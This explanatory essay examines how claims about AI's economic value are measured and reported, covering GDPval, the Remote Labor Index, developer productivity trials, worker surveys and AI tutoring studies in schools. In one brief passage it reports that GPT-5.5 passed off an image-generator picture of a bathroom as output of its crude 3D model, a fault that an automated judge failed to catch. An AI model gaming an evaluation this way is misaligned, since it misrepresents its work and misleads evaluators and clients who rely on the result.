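Votes for the better answer and scores on mathematics competitions are poor measures of economic value. OpenAI designed GDPval to measure it more closely. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a sales quote or compiling an investigator's report, come from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced a finished piece of work for each. For the published scores, other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with the human's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which is which. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Two experts agree about 71% of the time.

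When OpenAI launched the GDPval benchmark in 2025, it said that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. It cautioned that these figures covered only the model's running time and the price of using it, and left out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the model into a workplace. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* both reported the claim and the caveat.

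Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time GPT-5 saves when experts review its work and redo it if necessary. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work beat the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

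| Model | Wins against expert | Speed-up, model's time only | Speed-up, one attempt with review | Speed-up, repeated attempts with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Ranking the four models by raw speed-up reverses their correct order. GPT-4o was the fastest, but using it would have slowed experts down because they would have had to redo most of its work. Reviewing also limits how much better models can speed experts up. Even if GPT-5's work had always been good enough, experts would have spent 109 minutes checking it and been only about 3.6 times as fast.

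These estimates may be too low. They count any work that doesn't beat the expert's as useless, even when it ties, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but subpar. They also assume that nobody needs to review the human's work. But the estimates may also be too high, because they leave out integration and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Catastrophic mistakes made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures.

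OpenAI published all of these figures, but someone who saw only the hundredfold claim, even with its caveat, would be unlikely to guess that review and rework reduce it to a factor of 1.12 or 1.39. The analysis also covers only OpenAI's models, because the company could not get cost estimates for its rivals' models.

### A different picture from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 projects, most of them real jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. They include animations, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

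In October 2025 the best system on the freelance-project benchmark, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, even though ties count as passes. On GDPval, GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, not counting ties. The benchmarks differ mainly in the kind of work they contain. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, where models are strong, while the freelance projects call for drawings, video and three-dimensional models, and take much longer.

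Scores on both benchmarks have risen. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest GDPval score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Newer models have probably passed that score. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

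Some of that rise reflects better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham think the first round probably understated what models could do, because each model had only an hour and little of the relevant software. In the July tests, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

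The choice of judge can matter even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave. It couldn't reliably open and inspect design files, so it was likely to miss faults such as GPT-5.5 using an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom instead of making the picture from its crude 3D model.

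An earlier figure for Fable 5 is a good example of how to report incomplete results. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, with a score of 16.1% at that point. The Center for AI Safety disclosed the number of missing projects and calculated that in the worst case, if Fable 5 had failed all 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

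The Remote Labor Index is also selective, but Mazeika and colleagues disclose what they left out. They excluded jobs that require teamwork or conversation with a client, which probably raises the scores. They also excluded back-end programming because evaluators could not easily inspect it on the project's website. This probably lowers the scores, since models are good at coding. A critic who quotes 15.8% and ignores GDPval because its scores are high is also reporting selectively.

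### From a score to a benefit

Neither benchmark measures benefit directly. In both, the model gets complete instructions and submits its work once, whereas real work often begins with finding out what the client or manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the context. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they think very high scores would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs disappear.

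A GDPval score of 74% is therefore good evidence that a model can produce many kinds of office document to a professional standard. To show that the model benefits society, a developer also has to show that people use it for such tasks, that they still save time after checking its work, and that the time saved outweighs the drawbacks, including those for people who don't share in the saving. Reporting every benchmark score would not be enough to show any of this.

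### The developers' case

Developers can give innocent reasons for much of this. Old tests stop being useful once every leading model scores close to the maximum, so developers have to move to new ones. About 60% of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found had come out in 2024 or 2025. Near-maximum scores are a good reason to drop a test, but they don't explain why developers so often replace it with one that no rival uses.

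Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out results. An announcement with 200 scores would be unreadable, but it can link to a model card with the rest. This helps only if the developer doesn't choose the card's contents in the same way.

Developers can also point out that outsiders publish results that developers leave out. Brand and Burnham cite the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When OpenAI launched the benchmark, it published results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that developers publish only results that favour them, although a benchmark on which a rival wins can still promote the whole industry.

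Outside testing works best for models already on sale and for tests that outsiders can afford. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, which makes evaluations like it expensive to repeat. Outsiders also can't recover the scores of variants that a developer tried and withdrew. To account for those variants, someone would have to register each evaluation before its results were known.

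## What productivity claims measure and what they leave out

When OpenAI's researchers counted review and rework, GPT-5's speed-up on GDPval fell from roughly 100 times to 1.12 or 1.39 times. Productivity gains in real workplaces can shrink in the same way, because several steps separate a faster draft from a more profitable firm or a better-paid worker. Evaluators can measure at any of these steps, and a gain at one step may not carry through to the next.

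| Metric | What it counts | Why a gain may not reach the next metric |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | Minutes from start to finish on a set task | People may finish sooner without producing more |
| Volume of output | Documents, lines of code or closed tickets | The extra output may be wordier, or come in smaller pieces, without saving anyone time |
| Self-reported time saved | Workers' own estimates | Workers may forget their own checking, and seldom know how long colleagues spend on it |
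| Quality after checking | Usable work, net of review and repairs | Good work may wait behind a slower stage, or nobody may need more of it |
| Firm output | Sales or production per hour worked | Owners may keep the gain, or customers may get it as lower prices |
| Wages | Pay per worker | – |

Suppose analysts write reports and a manager reviews each one before it goes to a client. Without AI, a report takes 160 minutes: 120 for the analyst to draft, 20 for the analyst to check and 20 for the manager to review. With an AI assistant, drafting takes 60 minutes, but checking takes 35 because the analyst didn't look up the figures, and the manager's review takes 30. One report in five also comes back for 25 minutes of corrections, which adds an average of 5 minutes per report. The total is now 130 minutes, so the assistant halves drafting time but reduces the labour in each report by only 19%.

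The firm's output could still fall. Suppose each analyst has 420 minutes a day for reports and the manager has 300 for reviews. The firm used to finish 15 reports a day. The analysts can now write 21, but the manager can review only 10. If the analysts take over enough of the reviewing, the firm can finish about 18 reports a day, 23% more than before. A vendor could truthfully advertise the halved drafting time in either case.

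### Time to finish a task

One of the earliest and most repeated figures is that programmers work 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It comes from a 2022 experiment described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou et al., 2023). Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The team recruited 95 freelancers, randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple web server. In each group, 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it.

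The difference is large, and chance is unlikely to explain it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The freelancers also had a reason to hurry, since they earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the quality of the code beyond requiring it to pass 12 automatic tests. They also warn that the result may not carry over to large collaborative projects.

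Later publicity was less careful. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), which used GitHub's own usage data, repeated the 55.8% figure and added that users accept about 30% of Copilot's suggestions, "representing real productivity gains". But programmers can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and later rewrite or delete the code, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they became more productive.

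*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three.

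Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

METR later explained that it had considered emphasising the programmers' mistaken beliefs instead of the slowdown. The evidence for the mistaken beliefs was stronger, and METR thought that finding was more likely to hold in other settings. It led with the slowdown because the effect was real and in tension with its earlier finding that AI could do increasingly long tasks. Playing down an awkward result because the researchers expected it to mislead people would also have been selective reporting.

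The slowdown does not show how current AI coding tools affect productivity. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and they knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might already help a great deal with unfamiliar code or new projects, and that better models might help even in the setting they studied.

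### The gains that METR's second trial could not see

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, and METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

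METR had trouble running the study because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI.

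A trial understates the time AI saves when participants leave out the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. Using AI on all ten would save 21.5%. If the programmer submits only the seven, the trial will find a saving of 5%, however carefully the researchers run it.

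The argument depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt their judgement. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger who writes as TFD checked this with METR's published data. AI reduced the time taken by about 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Their predictions were therefore informative, though the measured savings were modest. TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and programmers, deliberately choosing values that favoured AI, and estimated a saving of 20%. Nobody can properly correct for tasks that were never in the data, but METR has good grounds for thinking its estimates are probably too low.

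It is harder to tell whether other problems make the estimated effect of AI on productivity too high or too low. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, such as more documentation or more tests.

People have both overstated and understated the update. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

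### How much people produce

Counting output is easier than timing work, and the counts can be very large. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. TecStudio's headline, *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), presents this increase in code as 45 times higher productivity.

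In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2024. It added that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That self-reported gain is half the increase in code.

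If the June and October figures used the same metric, code per engineer would have risen more than fivefold in one quarter. It is hard to believe that useful work grew that much. The figures may not be comparable, since one describes a typical engineer and the other may be an average, which a few people running many agents could raise greatly.

Companies also announce the share of their code that AI writes. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Google's share had reached 75%, up from 25% in October 2024. A high share shows that people use the tool, but a company could reach 90% without saving any time. The share also depends on which code counts. When Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer 50%. Redwood considered 90% plausible only if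 the count included code such as scripts that people run once and throw away. The share under the stricter metric has since risen to roughly what he claimed. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code by May 2026, and Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, reports about 90% from the securities filing.

Lines of code can be a very misleading measure of productivity. In METR's first trial, programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. A study that counted only lines would have reported a large productivity gain.

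### Minutes saved, according to workers

OpenAI's main workplace claim is that people who use ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large companies, save 40 to 60 minutes a day. The figure comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which combined usage data with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. OpenAI states plainly that the workers reported these savings themselves, but the presentation still favours the product in several ways.

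The minutes are per "active day", so days on which somebody didn't use ChatGPT don't lower the average. A chart of time saved per week has categories from 0 to more than 10 hours, but none for people who lost time. In another result, 75% of workers said AI had improved "either the speed or quality" of their work, so someone who works faster but makes more mistakes counts as a success.

OpenAI also reports a different benefit for each department: faster problem-solving for IT workers (87%), faster campaigns for marketing and product staff (85%), better employee engagement for human resources (75%) and faster code delivery for engineers (73%). These may be the outcomes that matter most to each group. But if every department answered questions about several outcomes, reporting only the best result for each would produce the same list. The full questionnaire and all its results would show which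 explanation is correct.

Surveys by organisations that don't sell AI have found smaller savings. In a British government trial at the end of 2024, 20,000 officials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and email, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) collect three more estimates in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization. Users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours in the United States, 3.8% in South Korea and about 3% in Denmark.

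| Who reported the saving | Reported saving | Equivalent in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise users | 40–60 minutes per active day | 40–60 minutes |
| British officials with Copilot | 26 minutes a day | 26 minutes |
| US workers who use AI | 5.4% of hours | 26 minutes |
| South Korean workers who use AI | 3.8% of hours | 18 minutes |
| Danish workers who use AI | About 3% of hours | 14 minutes |

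OpenAI's figure is roughly two to four times the others, but much of the gap may come from averaging over active days instead of all working days. A person who saves 50 minutes on each of three active days in a five-day week saves 30 minutes per working day. OpenAI's respondents also work for companies that chose to pay for the product.

All five figures rely on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. METR's programmers greatly overestimated the benefit of AI. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated it, estimating a gain of 35% when the measured reduction in time was 55.8%. Self-reports are therefore unreliable, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them.

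The wording of the question also matters. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased their speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. One explanation is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that might have taken a week by hand but wasn't worth a week of work. An employee survey by Anthropic fits this pattern. Staff reported a 50% increase in productivity, mostly from doing more work and only slightly from spending less time on each kind of task.

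METR checked seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had learned to distrust their impressions. The sample may also be biased in AI's favour, since only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied.

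### The return on investment of a composite firm

Vendors can convert reported time savings into a financial estimate by commissioning a "Total Economic Impact" study from the research company Forrester. Forrester interviews and surveys customers, combines their answers into a hypothetical "composite organization", and calculates what that organisation would spend and gain. Microsoft commissioned such a study for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the 2025 report gave a return on investment of 116% over three years for a composite organisation with 25,000 employees.

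Microsoft supplied the names of the customers to interview, as is usual in these studies. A company that tried Copilot and cancelled is less likely to be on such a list than a satisfied one. The composite is therefore closer to the best few offices in the earlier example than to the average office. Merging the answers into a single firm also hides how much the customers differed.

Forrester reduces the benefits to allow for risk and assumes that employees put only part of the time they save to productive use. But Copilot is so cheap compared with a salary that a small saving still gives a good return. At its original list price of $30 a month, with labour at $40 an hour and half of the saved time put to use, an employee covers the licence by saving 90 minutes a month. An employee who saves 26 minutes on each of 20 working days appears to return almost six times the price, before training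 and other costs. The return depends mainly on the minutes people report saving and the share of that time Forrester assumes they use productively, and neither figure comes from the firm's accounts.

### What remains after checking

In late 2025, instead of asking workers, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 real conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes unaided, and AI reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that annual US productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points if the whole economy adopted these models over ten years.

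The conversations don't show what people did afterwards. If someone turns a 90-minute task into an 18-minute conversation and then spends 30 minutes checking and editing the result, they save 47% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges this omission and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings. It also compared Claude's estimates with tracked times for 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than the programmers' own forecasts. However, that comparison tested estimates of how long tasks take people and didn't measure how much time AI saves.

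A later edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, from January 2026, accounted for tasks at which Claude fails. The software-industry site SaaStr reports that this reduced the estimated productivity boost from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for tasks on Claude's website and to 1.0 for the harder tasks that businesses send to the model through their own software. The Decoder covered the revision under the headline *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic's decision to publish the lower estimates suggests that it does not report only favourable numbers.

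Two parts of the British government published different accounts of Copilot. The 26-minute figure comes from the Government Digital Service, which asked officials to estimate their own savings and had no comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-licence pilot over roughly the same months. In a small set of observed tasks, its staff wrote summaries and emails faster and better with Copilot, though they saved very little time on emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

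The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. This is weaker than evidence of no gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department had collected little data on it. A selective account could quote the 26 minutes and omit the results for slides and spreadsheets, or quote the department's conclusion and omit the better summaries and the limited data on productivity.

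Evidence on code quality is also mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2024 GitHub trial with 202 programmers, in which Copilot improved code readability by 3.6% and reliability by 2.9%. It also cites data from the work systems of more than 10,000 programmers, who merged 98% more batches of code while review time rose by 91% and their organisations delivered software no faster. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026, individuals in a panel of 22,000 programmers were still producing more, but review time and bugs were growing several times faster. The panel's data come from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams and so gains when managers worry about bottlenecks. Neither the panel nor the data on 10,000 programmers comes from a randomised trial, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

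### Firm output and wages

Productivity gains for individual workers sometimes hold up under every check. Merola and colleagues cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised both the productivity and the quality of agents' work, especially among less experienced agents. The evidence that firms as a whole produce more is much weaker so far.

The broadest recent evidence is a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to a summary by Merola and colleagues, about 70% of firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the following three years, which is less than Anthropic's first estimate for a single year.

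These answers are self-reports too. Executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. Few firms could detect a 1% gain among everything else that affects their results. The three years also include a long period when models were much weaker than they are now.

Better records exist for wages and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations that AI could affect, to official data on their pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but two years after the launch of ChatGPT there was no detectable effect on their pay or hours.

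The Danish study is the strongest evidence that reported time savings don't necessarily raise pay, because its measure of pay doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But it can't show that workers didn't save the time they reported. If they saved 3% of their time and employers passed on a tenth of that gain as pay, pay would rise by 0.3%, which is too little for the study to detect. The study also follows people who used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and average earnings can hide losses among particular groups.

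Some of the time that AI saves may go to leisure. In a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers that Merola and colleagues describe, people who saved more time were hardly more likely to report producing more, but the share of working time they spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. An employer who bought AI to increase output might count this as a failure, but an easier day benefits the worker. A critic who cites flat wages as proof that AI has done nothing for workers is therefore reporting outcomes selectively, like a vendor who cites the minutes saved but not wages.

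### A developer's trial of lost skills

None of the six metrics measures whether people still learn to do the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library new to them, and randomly selected who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

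The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic published the trial although the clear result was unfavourable, and gave that result its own article on the company's website.

The trial was small, and because the quiz came straight after the work, it can't show whether the gap lasts. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did well on the quiz, while those who handed over the whole task did badly. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

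One such trial can't show how often developers publish unfavourable results, and a company that presents itself as careful also benefits from being candid about risks. But most productivity claims leave out the outcome that the trial measured. In OpenAI's survey, 75% of workers said that AI let them complete tasks they previously could not. OpenAI describes this as an expansion of workers' skills, but the survey did not test what those workers could do without AI afterwards.

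## Impact studies in schools and clinics

Schools and clinics can often measure final results more directly than offices can, because pupils sit exams and patients' recovery can be observed. But evaluators make four choices that can turn a mixed result into a claim of benefit: which outcome to report, which users to count, what to compare them with, and how long to wait before measuring.

Suppose a school gives half its classes an AI tutor for a year. Their practice marks rise by 20%, but their summer exam marks are no better than those of the other classes, which use ordinary practice software. The AI classes do better in the exam than last year's classes, which had no software. The one pupil in ten who uses the tutor every week also does well in the exam, perhaps because keen pupils use tutors more. In a quiz the day after a tutored lesson, the AI classes are ahead, but the lead is gone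 by the summer. The tutor's maker could truthfully advertise any of the four favourable results, but none of them would give another school a good reason to expect better exam results.

### Practice marks and exam marks

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared practice and exam marks in mathematics among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some pupils practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Compared with pupils who practised without AI, those using the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Those using the hint version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. An evaluator who reported only the practice marks would have shown a large benefit from both chatbots and omitted the plain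 one's harm to learning.

Saving teachers time can conflict with pupils' learning. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. The trial found that AI could undermine learning, and students described the AI-assisted classes as less interesting and less enjoyable. A summary that reported only the hours saved would be accurate but would omit these findings.

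The length of follow-up matters even when pupils work without help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI mathematics tutor in which a mastery rule got more pupils to answer three questions correctly in a row, but did not by itself improve their results on a delayed test. The delayed results were most encouraging when the AI was part of the mastery routine, but even those gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material from one exercise that pupils had practised.

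### Three trials with different answers

Three large trials reported in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, covers secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, is a Tennessee study of Khan Academy, a website for practising schoolwork, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a tutor that the University of Maryland built for its own students.

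| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the trial | The developer, with the education organisation Fab AI | Outside economists, with data from Khan Academy | The university that built the tool |
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in mathematics in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
| Main outcome | Mathematics test written for the trial | The district's regular mathematics test | Final course grades |
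| Registered in advance | Yes, one primary outcome | Yes, two primary outcomes, one still to come | The abstract mentions no registration |
| Average effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 after eight weeks | About +0.06 per school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course; −0.29 across all courses |
| Differences between students | Stronger pupils gained more | None detected | First-generation students lost more |

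An effect of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. However, the three studies measured different things. In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons built around the AI, while the Tennessee pupils could ignore their tutor and most of the Maryland students never opened theirs.

### Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI randomly assigned about half of 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks questions instead of giving answers, in two of their four weekly lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, registered pupils' mathematics achievement as the only primary outcome before the lessons began.

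In the analysis plan, the researchers also committed to separate estimates for five topics, such as algebra and geometry. They dropped these because the test had too few questions on each topic, and they disclosed the change. They also registered a plan to test teachers' mathematics, but the main text of the report gives no results for teachers.

Comparing final scores alone gives an effect of 0.216 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores gives the published effect of 0.258, which is significant. Comparing the two groups' gains gives 0.317. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started with lower scores, and the published figure is not the largest of the three.

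The effect varied widely around this average. Google and Fab AI estimate that it grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting ability, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 and a pupil one below it gained about 0.06. The report discusses this openly and describes it as the opposite of what the developers want. An appendix reports that the effect was about +0.35 in Grade 8 and −0.08 in Grade 7. The Grade 7 loss is statistically significant, but it comes from only 16 classes, too few for the usual significance tests to be reliable. It is weak evidence of harm, but would still be relevant to a school considering Gemini for its youngest pupils.

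Google's public statements are stronger than its report. *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* describes a "positive profound effect", and *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* says pupils made gains equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion uses a published estimate of how much pupils in low- and middle-income countries usually learn. It implies that they normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so even a moderate effect equals more than a year of progress. The same effect of 0.258 standard deviations would equal fewer months of progress in a country where pupils learn faster.

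"Years of progress" also suggests lasting gains. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), data collection ended on 10 December 2025, five days after the lessons finished, so the trial can't show how much pupils remembered a term later. Outsiders cannot get the data, even on request, according to the same entry.

The comparison classes had ordinary lessons. The Gemini classes received tablets or computers, worked in pairs and had someone on hand to fix technical problems. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that they tested this whole package and say that the teachers mattered as much as the software. Giving the comparison classes the same devices and lesson plans with non-AI software would have shown how much Gemini itself added.

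### Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low used a more demanding comparison. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions. The other grades continued as usual, which in 14 of the 18 schools included using other practice software. In the registered analysis, pupils with Khan Academy gained 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term, a statistically significant difference. The estimate of 0.06 standard deviations per school year falls slightly short of significance.

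Very little of this gain probably came from the AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain per hour of practice was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that Khanmigo helped the pupils who did use it, but the test results can be explained without it.

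Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wrote about the trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He gives the 0.06 figure and admits that pupils rarely used the tutor, but prefers a third result, 0.14 standard deviations, which he calls "the number I want to anchor on". That figure is also in the paper's abstract. It comes from the second year, when pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.084 on average, but only about 61% were in remedial sessions at any given time because pupils leave when they catch up. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14.

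This calculation credits the whole gain to pupils who were still attending, so 0.14 is too high if those who had left kept some benefit. Khan instead describes 0.14 as a comparison of only the pupils who stayed for the entire second year. Oreopoulos and Low avoided that comparison because the pupils who respond best are the most likely to leave, which would make the programme look worse than it is. The post openly reports the lower figures, so this is a matter of emphasis, but a school district pays for every pupil it enrols, and 0.14 does not measure the average effect across all of them.

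### The dosage problem

Reporting a product's effect only among people who used it as recommended is especially misleading when few people did. Laurence Holt's Education Next article *The 5 Percent Problem* examined this in online mathematics programs. Makers or their researchers had reported good results for pupils who used the programs as recommended. According to the summary in Horn (2024), *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, the effects were 0.26 standard deviations for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL, but in each study only about 5% of pupils had used the program that much.

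The Khan Academy figure of 0.26 came from a 2022 study of 99 school districts. According to Education Next's *The Practice Problem*, 4.7% of pupils reached the recommended dose of 30 minutes a week. If the other pupils gained nothing, the average effect across all pupils would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01. They probably gained something, so the true average may be higher. But 0.26 may overstate the effect on the pupils who reached the dose, because pupils who practise every week without being made to are likely to be more motivated and might have improved anyway.

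Macmillan Learning's *How the AI Tutor Drives Student Success* reports that the company's AI tutor can lead to significant gains when students "meaningfully engage" with it. To judge this claim, a college needs to know how many students engaged this way and how well comparable students did without the tutor.

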